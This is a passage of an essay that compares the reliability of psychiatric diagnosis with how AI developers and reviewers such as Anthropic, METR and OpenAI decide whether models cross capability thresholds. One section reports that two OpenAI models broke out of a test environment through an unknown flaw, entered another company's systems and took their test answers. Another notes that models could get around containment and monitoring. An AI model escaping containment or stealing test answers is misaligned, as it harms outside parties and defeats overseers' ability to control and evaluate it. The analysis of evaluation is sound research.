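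Spitzer, Williams and Endicott objected that this lowered the standard. Psychiatric researchers had long treated kappas below 0.4 as poor, and the DSM-III team had reserved "good agreement" for those above 0.7. The three also pointed out that the skin infection researchers cited in the medical comparison had called their own agreement "poor", so those figures could hardly be used to show what medicine considers acceptable.

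Kraemer's group replied that standards should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that doctors find useful in practice, and that Fleiss had set his standard before anyone had much experience with kappa. The wording changed again when the results appeared a year later, and the band from 0.20 to 0.39, which the commentary had called "acceptable", became "questionable".

How reliable the diagnoses appear depends heavily on the scale used. Regier and colleagues rated 14 of the 23 diagnoses they had tested adequately as good or very good, because those had kappas of at least 0.40. Under the DSM-III team's standard, only dementia would have qualified as good.

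Spitzer, Williams and Endicott were right that a comparison with pelvic examinations shows how much disagreement doctors tolerate, not how much is safe. But their preferred benchmark of 0.66 came from a trial in which clinicians chose their own patients, so DSM-5's lower figures don't prove that diagnosis had got worse. The commentary proposing the new scale appeared in January 2012, after the last interviews had taken place in October 2011. Nothing suggests that the scale was fitted to the results, but it would have been harder to dispute if it had been published before the first interview. AI developers who plan to measure agreement on their thresholds could avoid the same argument by announcing beforehand what level they would regard as a failure.

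### One interview or two

Much of the difference between high and low kappas comes from the evidence the second clinician sees. If both clinicians hear the same interview, they can disagree only about what it means. In a test-retest design, each clinician conducts a separate interview, so they may ask different questions, follow up different answers or hear a different story, all of which lowers agreement.

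In the DSM-III trials, clinicians already agreed more in joint interviews (a kappa of 0.78 for axis I) than in separate ones (0.66). The difference was smaller for ratings of how much stress patients had been under, for which *DSM-III field trials: II* (1979) reports 0.62 for joint interviews and 0.58 for separate ones.

A more recent study applied both methods to nearly the same group of people. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* compared the diagnosis made straight after an interview with one based on its audio recording and with one from a second interview. For the disorder of sexual interest and arousal, the diagnoses differed in 5 of 99 cases using the recording (kappa 0.89) and in 15 of 100 using a second interview (kappa 0.69). The recordings alone would therefore have understated how often two interviews led to different diagnoses.

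The two methods suit different questions. To know whether another hospital would confirm a diagnosis, a patient needs the result from separate interviews, because the second hospital would conduct its own. Psychiatric News called the exclusive use of separate interviews a crucial innovation of the DSM-5 trials. A committee checking whether its wording is clear can learn more from a shared interview, which removes differences in questioning. Reed and colleagues argue that the DSM-5 trials tested psychiatric diagnosis in general more than they tested the new manual.

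The APA had not changed the criteria for major depression since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 results. For generalized anxiety disorder, Regier and colleagues compared the old criteria with the proposed revision in the same trial and found no substantial difference in reliability.

Separate interviews can still produce good agreement if they are structured. In a structured interview, the clinician works through set questions, so two interviewers are more likely to collect the same information. *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders* (Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2001) reported mostly good to excellent reliability when 362 outpatients had the same structured interview twice, with independent interviewers. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people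 standardized questions twice, on average nine days apart. They agreed about major depression in 54 of the 60 cases, for a kappa of 0.77.

Agreement in this study was far above the 0.28 from the DSM-5 trials, although both used separate interviews and DSM-5 criteria. Fixed questions probably explain much of the difference, but this study also used a convenience sample of 60 people and asked whether they had ever had the disorder. With so few people, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.95. Most clinicians don't use structured interviews in daily work, which is why the organisers of the DSM-III and DSM-5 trials left them out.

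### Two readers or two test teams

The same choice arises when a company wants to know whether evaluators agree that an AI model has crossed its threshold for cyberattacks. It could give two evaluators the transcript of one test and ask each for a verdict, as when a second psychiatrist listens to a recording. Or it could give two teams the model itself and let each choose its own prompts, tools and number of attempts. One team might then get a working attack out of the model while the other gives up too early. If the company reports only the first kind of agreement, it leaves out differences in how teams elicit the model's abilities, which may be the largest source of disagreement.

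A company should ideally measure both how often two readers of the same transcript agree and how often two test teams agree. If the readers disagree, the company should look at the threshold's wording, and if only the test teams disagree, it should look at how they test. The counterpart of a structured interview would be a fixed test procedure with set tools and a set budget. Two teams that followed it would probably agree more often, but both might miss something that a freer search would have found.

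AI evaluators can distinguish a change in the test subject from a difference between testers more cleanly than psychiatrists can. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* notes that a patient's condition may change between two interviews, or the patient may remember the earlier answers and try to match them. An AI developer can give two evaluation teams the same saved version of a model, with no memory of the earlier test. The model may still respond differently from one attempt to the next, but the developer can measure this variation by having one team repeat its own test.

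### Clinicians with the same evidence

The best recent results for written guidance come from a test of the draft guidelines for the 11th revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). Reed and colleagues ran the study at 28 centres in 13 countries. Pairs drawn from 339 clinicians interviewed 1,806 patients together and then made their diagnoses separately. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. The clinicians had only brief training in the guidelines and no structured interview to follow. Overall, agreement was better than in earlier trials of the equivalent ICD-10 guidelines, even though one clinician in those trials interviewed the patient and then presented the case to the others, which probably inflated agreement.

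This is good evidence that clinicians can apply the guidelines consistently to the same information, but weaker evidence about ordinary practice. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* quotes the finished manual, published in March 2024, as saying that field studies had "confirmed" its reliability. The studies that measured agreement put two clinicians from the same centre in one room, so they could not show whether a patient would receive the same diagnosis at another clinic, or whether psychiatrists in Japan and Brazil would diagnose the same patient alike. The study covered 13 countries but did not repeat the comparison that had exposed the gap between New York and London.

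*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* comes closer to that comparison. In 2025, a total of 1,038 doctors in 19 European and South American countries each read one or two of nine written cases, translated into local languages, and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for many judges, was 0.48. Experienced doctors agreed no more often than beginners.

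Agreement varied widely from case to case. For a case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors chose the diagnosis the researchers had intended. For one case of schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Four of the nine cases came from the schizophrenia spectrum, where doctors disagreed most, so a different selection of cases would have produced a different alpha. The researchers did not tell the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria, so the study shows how doctors diagnose decades after explicit criteria were introduced. They might diagnose differently with the criteria in front of them.

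Raters can disagree even when they apply a single criterion to the same evidence. In *Interrater reliability of the DSM-5 and ICD-11 Criterion A for PTSD*, ten raters read 200 parents' descriptions of their worst experience as a parent and judged whether each experience met the definition of a traumatic event, which a PTSD diagnosis requires. Overall kappa was 0.43. The raters did not conduct interviews or weigh rival diagnoses, so much of their disagreement must have come from how they read the definition or the descriptions.

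### How much of the improvement was due to the criteria?

The headline figures for diagnostic agreement don't isolate the effect of written criteria, because the patients and the method changed along with the manual. For schizophrenia, the kappa rose from 0.57 in the studies that Spitzer and Fleiss pooled to 0.81 in the DSM-III manual's account of its trials, then fell to 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. The DSM-III figure partly reflects shared interviews, and the DSM-5 figure comes from the strictest test of the three.

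The DSM-5 comparison for generalized anxiety disorder avoided this problem, but both versions already had explicit criteria. It shows that one revision of those criteria made little difference to agreement, but it doesn't show how much agreement improved when criteria first replaced prose. Most AI thresholds are still written in prose, so developers can still make the comparison that psychiatry missed. They could give evaluators the same test results with the old wording and with stricter wording, and count the disagreements under each.

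Clinicians can reach moderate to high agreement on many common disorders when they have explicit guidance and the same information. When they gather their own information in a busy clinic, they still agree well about dementia, autism and PTSD, but badly about depression and generalized anxiety, two of the most familiar diagnoses. The written criteria did not specify which questions to ask, and studies with structured interviews suggest that this omission reduced agreement considerably.

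## Do AI evaluators agree that a threshold has been crossed?

In February 2026, after more than two years of applying its own thresholds, Anthropic (2026) reported finding them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. It gave biological weapons as one example of this "zone of ambiguity". When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. But it had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and its uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

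Anthropic blamed the immature science of model evaluation. Two of its 2026 rulings on AI research are publicly documented in enough detail to check that explanation, and better tests would have settled only part of each dispute.

### Sixteen colleagues and one question

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, under an older version of its policy. The policy's threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, applied to any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, internal teams tested the model and wrote a report, another internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold.

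Automated tests no longer helped much. Anthropic could easily rule out the threshold if a model scored below levels chosen in advance, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. High scores did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the tasks were short and a researcher's job requires reliable work over long periods. Anthropic therefore based its ruling mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

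The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could do the job.

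The true count was fifteen, with one answer missing. METR reviewed the decision that spring, and Anthropic told it that one of the five had never answered the question directly but "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

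### What METR made of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated the choice of answers a significant problem, on a scale of minor, significant and critical. An employee who saw a 49% chance and one who saw a 1% chance would have ticked the same box. Fifteen ticks in that box could mean that everyone thought the threshold was remote, or that everyone put the chance close to 50%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

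The survey's wording may also have pushed answers downwards. Employees could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called both the wording and the small number of responses minor issues.

METR gave the same grade to the follow-up messages, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even without pressure, it was a problem that Anthropic messaged only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of them had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too. The follow-up could therefore correct answers that overstated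 the risk but not answers that understated it. Ward's 1962 study was fairer in this respect because both psychiatrists had to account for a disagreement.

More basically, METR doubted whether employees can make such estimates. Its own randomized trials of AI and programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of their guesses about the most anyone could get out of a model they had barely used. It graded this problem as significant, along with a gap in Anthropic's argument. The gap was that a model unable to replace researchers entirely might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any model meeting the threshold.

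METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and it rated none of its own criticisms as critical. It identified five main claims in Anthropic's argument and agreed with four. It was uncertain about the fifth, which was that the lack of full automation was enough to treat the risk as low.

But METR relied largely on other evidence, and would probably have disagreed on the basis of Anthropic's published case alone. It was reassured by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could not have had that record when it decided to release the model. A simple tally would count the two organisations as agreeing about Opus 4.6, although METR thought Anthropic had not shown what it claimed to show.

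Disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold does less harm if the safeguard applies either way. Anthropic had already committed to one such safeguard when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5. To avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments", it promised to write a report on sabotage risks, to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

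### Why there is no kappa

Nobody appears to have published a kappa for a decision about a capability threshold. The closest thing to a reliability study is the Opus 4.6 survey, in which 16 people answered the same question about the same model.

Before the follow-up, 11 of the 16 people had chosen "unlikely" and five had chosen something else. Sixteen people make 120 pairs, of which 55 agreed on "unlikely" and 10 agreed on something else, for a total of 65, or 54%. This may overstate agreement, because it counts the five as agreeing with one another when they may have picked different answers. If people had answered at random in the same proportions, 57% of pairs would have agreed. Kappa is therefore (54.2 − 57.0)/(100 − 57.0), or −0.07.

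This kappa doesn't measure how much the 16 employees agreed, although it looks like agreement slightly worse than chance. With 16 judges and a single case, the version of kappa for many judges is always −1/15 unless everyone agrees, so a fifteen-to-one split and an even split would have given the same figure. A meaningful kappa would require the same employees to answer the question about several models of different ability.

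METR's verdicts on the five claims don't show whether evaluators agree that a threshold has been crossed. Its reviewers chose the claims and had read Anthropic's reasoning before they judged it. They also published a single grade for each claim, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

### Two routes to one threshold

By July, Anthropic was using a different test for AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, excellent research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. Of these fields, Anthropic currently assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

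The first is substitution. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. It has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
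- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- The cause is such that, if the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, which together amount to a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

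Doubling the pace of AI progress also requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, the speedup in work must be the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. By this estimate, if AI has only doubled researchers' output, the threshold is still far away.

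### Verdicts from August to November

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered its models up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's own software, but Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's estimate of an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused an earlier speedup in 2025, but believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

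The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". The public version did express doubt about Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident about its assessment of this model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

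On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, again rated the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic found that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR also tested the model, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own.

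The tone changed when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In its October 26 prospectus, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a November 2 amendment, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published two documents three days later. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". According to Zinner, however, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking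 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. The two organisations differed mainly over how much doubt the public should have been told about.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), carried the analysis forward to the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

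Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was giving her own opinion rather than METR's, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the parts Anthropic had removed.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus again to state that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

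| Date in 2026 | Who judged | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Progress up to July 15 | Below a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Low risk, in line with trends |
| November 2 | Anthropic | The company | "May imminently meet" |
| November 5 | METR | Models of July 15 | Plausibly crossed |
| November 6 | Cotra | Progress up to October | Crossed |
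| November 9 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic | The company and its expected progress | Met |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. METR's "plausibly" referred to July and Cotra's "crossed" to October, and an accelerating company could cross the threshold in those three months. Other differences in the table would remain even if everyone had assessed the same date.

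### Disagreements about the evidence

METR's role in reviewing the August report was like that of a second clinician listening to a recorded interview, since Anthropic had collected the data and METR judged what they meant. Even so, METR found that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

People outside Anthropic and METR had less evidence, because Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. Their verdicts therefore depended heavily on METR's. Access varied even within METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the report in October, was based only on the internal version. The November team also received data on training and experiments and interviewed staff.

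The choice of models also affects the verdict. METR's published case relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. Mowshowitz concedes that someone with only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including recent internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider without access to the internal models could reasonably reach a different verdict from an insider, even if both interpret the threshold the same way.

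A single model can also show a small gain on one measure and a large gain on another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, which is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and gave it fewer general skills. AECI is closer to the acceleration route and the researcher test is closer to the substitution route, so a specialised model could look ordinary on one and striking on the other.

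Finally, the estimates are far too imprecise to show whether acceleration has reached a factor of 2. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain. An acceleration of exactly 2 turns this into 81-fold, and METR's 1.97 turns it into about 76-fold. But the range that Mowshowitz reports, from 1.3 to 3, gives gains from about 17-fold to 729-fold. A range that wide can't separate 1.97 from 2, and METR didn't claim to separate them. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" and METR's "plausibly crossed" could both describe the same estimate, if Anthropic was reporting its midpoint and METR its upper half.

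### Disagreements about the wording

Two people with the same evidence could have reached opposite verdicts in November because of the phrase "observe or expect". The November 10 determination relied on expectation, so someone who thought the threshold required an observed doubling might have answered no.

Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". As Zinner explains, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced that progress is already over, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen for future models, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

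The text also sets two standards for the cause. The reasons must "likely relate" to automation in the sentence that introduces the acceleration route, but the detailed conditions require only that automation "plausibly" account for a substantial part of the doubling. An evaluator who put the chance of automation being the cause at 30% could answer no under the first standard and yes under the second.

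It is also unclear which rate of progress has to double. Mowshowitz gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. Neither period necessarily matches Anthropic's definition, which uses the fastest extended period of progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic attributes the 2025 speedup mostly to causes other than AI. If an evaluator included enough of that speedup in the baseline, progress in 2026 would have to be even faster to count as a doubling.

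Even the number of conditions is open to interpretation. Zinner treats the prospect of still greater acceleration as a separate requirement, while Cotra's two-point summary of the threshold includes only the doubling and its cause. The disagreement may not have affected any verdict in November, since Cotra expects the acceleration to lead to further acceleration anyway. It could matter in a year when progress had doubled but showed signs of levelling off.

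### A model or a company?

Anthropic's answer on November 9 was about one model, and its answer on November 10 was about the company's rate of progress. Zinner concludes that the two answers, which look contradictory, can both be true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees. He accepts the system card's verdict on biological weapons, and tentatively its verdict on misalignment, but objects to its verdict on AI research, which came only days after METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.

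The policy makes this dispute likely because it covers both substitution and acceleration. Substitution is a property of models, since Anthropic asks whether they could replace its researchers, while acceleration is a property of a research effort that uses many models, along with people and computers. The system card for Mythos 5.2 supports its conclusion about substitution well, because Anthropic found that the model did not seem close to replacing its staff. It is less clear what a yes or no about a single model would mean for acceleration.

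A company's progress could accelerate past the threshold without any one of its models appearing to cross it. Suppose each new model makes progress 10% faster than the one before. Every system card could accurately describe a modest step in line with the trend, as the card for Mythos 5.1 did, but after eight such models progress would be more than twice as fast as it was originally. Psychiatrists don't face this problem because they diagnose each patient separately and don't have to diagnose the group as a whole.

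The choice of unit also affects which safeguards follow. Most of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold concerns the company as a whole. It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of danger, pursue ambitious security research, and try to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to test them. These plans make sense whichever model took the company across the threshold. But Anthropic also uses the threshold to define "highly capable" models in its rules on external review, so someone has to decide which models qualify. In the amendment of November 10, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

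## Which wordings make evaluators disagree?

The disputes over Anthropic's threshold for AI research came partly from its wording, and similar faults appear in other companies' policies and in psychiatric criteria. Some are mistakes in how conditions fit together, which a careful editor could catch. Others are vague words such as "significantly", or comparisons with one side missing. These are harder to fix because the writer must first decide what the wording left open.

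### "And", "or" and "in conjunction with"

A single "and" or "or" can change how many cases a label covers, as the DSM-5 criteria for major depression show. A patient needs at least five of nine symptoms, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 227 meet this requirement. If the "or" became an "and", requiring both low mood and loss of interest, only 99 would qualify.

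In February 2026, a dispute over the phrase "in conjunction with" led to an accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first to be treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that describes the danger in one column and the required safeguards in the next. Part of the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both abilities might get around the systems that OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, but does not mention autonomy.

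The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating alone made this protection mandatory and that OpenAI had not put it in place. The charge was serious because SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties for violations (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), and said that the safeguards were meant to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view,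 according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The Midas Project has the better textual argument, though OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard in a table presumably addresses the danger beside it. The requirement in the safeguards column has no conditions, and another table in the framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy. There, OpenAI says it might respond with a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked area. If this applies only to autonomous models, it already covers most of what OpenAI says the cybersecurity row means. If it applies to every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the report anyway.

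But Calvin was probably wrong that the text was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out in April 2025, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for High cyber models, but added that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The commentary harshly criticized OpenAI's safety record, so its author had little reason to look for a lenient reading. OpenAI could have found the ambiguity ten months before the dispute by asking a few outsiders what the table required.

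The choice of reading had practical consequences because OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, which it conceded would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

Better wording would not have ended the argument, because under OpenAI's own reading someone still has to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

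### Many ways to qualify

A list that patients can satisfy in 227 ways puts very different people under one label. Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one. Even the shared symptom can take opposite forms, because the DSM counts sleeping too little and sleeping too much as the same symptom.

Long symptom lists also make clinicians disagree about patients who barely meet the threshold. Suppose a diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, a patient has exactly five, and two clinicians each have a 90% chance of noticing each one. A clinician who misses any of the five will not make the diagnosis, so each makes it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If their mistakes are independent, they will agree about this patient only 52% of the time. With a patient who has all nine symptoms, each would make the diagnosis more than 99% of the time.

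AI thresholds have fewer routes. OpenAI's three Critical thresholds and its High threshold for cybersecurity each have two, joined by "OR". Each additional route adds another chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes on each of two routes, and the errors are independent, the evaluator will wrongly say yes overall 19% of the time.

Tests can also require a combination of skills where the policy lists alternatives. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, "including by" automating whole operations or automating the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents of severe harm through either route and found that every one had required finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It therefore requires strong results on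 three benchmarks, one for each skill, for a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency and stayed below High.

OpenAI can defend this, because an inconsistent model may not remove a bottleneck to attacks at scale. But an outsider with only the policy might have rated GPT-5.2-Codex High just for finding flaws. The words "including by" add to the uncertainty, because they imply other routes that OpenAI has not listed.

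Each route to an AI threshold can also contain several undefined conditions. One route to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on previously unknown flaws) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment by exploiting such a flaw, then got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took the answers to their test. Several safety experts thought at least one of the models had reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

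Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, leaned towards yes but said OpenAI could use the phrase "of all severity levels" to argue that the model also had to demonstrate the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. "Many" would also be hard to establish from a break-in at one company. The second route requires a model to devise and carry out a "novel" attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a general goal, and it sets no condition on the severity or number of flaws. An evaluator could therefore answer no on the first route and yes on the second, and a single yes is enough.

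OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the two models in the July break-in met the Critical standard. Neither had been rated Critical by then, since Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model in September. In a public summary, OpenAI described Astra's abilities in terms close to the first route but left out "of all severity levels". Leaving the phrase out of a summary doesn't show that OpenAI's evaluators ignored it, but the description doesn't help outsiders understand what the phrase requires.

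### "Significant", "meaningful" and "sufficient"

Most DSM diagnoses require symptoms to cause "clinically significant" distress or impairment, and clinicians have to decide for themselves how much that is. The DSM is more specific about significant weight change, a symptom of depression, and gives the example of more than 5% of body weight in a month. Clinicians will rarely disagree about that because they can weigh the patient, but they have no comparable way to measure distress.

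AI developers rely on similar words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that all its members' biological thresholds described the help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Each developer had to judge how much help that was, and the Forum warned that this could make companies hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar terms from cybersecurity thresholds, including Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift", Amazon's "material uplift" and Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

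Evaluators can accept the same test results and still disagree about words like "significant". Suppose that 5% of volunteers complete a harmless practice task without a model and 8% with one. One evaluator might call the gain small because it is only three percentage points, while another calls it significant because successes rose by 60%. Both figures are correct, and the word "significant" doesn't specify which one to use.

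OpenAI's biological threshold leaves more room for disagreement because it does not say how many novices a model must enable to create a threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives 0.01% of novices and all novices as possible readings. If a million people tried, 0.01% would be a hundred.

Google DeepMind's threshold makes "sufficient" less vague by tying the uplift to expected harm, although evaluators still have to agree on what counts as severe. OpenAI's use of "sufficiently" is vaguer. Its High safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that is criticized in the same commentary because it would be adequate for any dangerous capability. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a model is High and still disagree about whether OpenAI has met its obligations.

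Degree words can even determine whether an evaluation takes place. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's investigations, reports that Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. Google did not argue that the increase was immaterial, but a numerical threshold, such as a given rise on a named test, would have made it easier for outsiders to see that Google owed a new evaluation.

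Numbers reduce disagreement only about the parts of a threshold they cover. Magic, a smaller developer, asks in its cybersecurity threshold whether a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. It also asks whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The time and money are exact, but evaluators could read "substantial chance" as 5% or 50%. In the version that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, only semicolons separate Magic's conditions, so evaluators also have to guess whether a model must meet one or all of them.

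### Help compared with what, and for whom?

A diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms that represent a change from how the patient functioned before, so clinicians compare patients with their own past rather than with an average person. They may misjudge that past, but they know which comparison to make.

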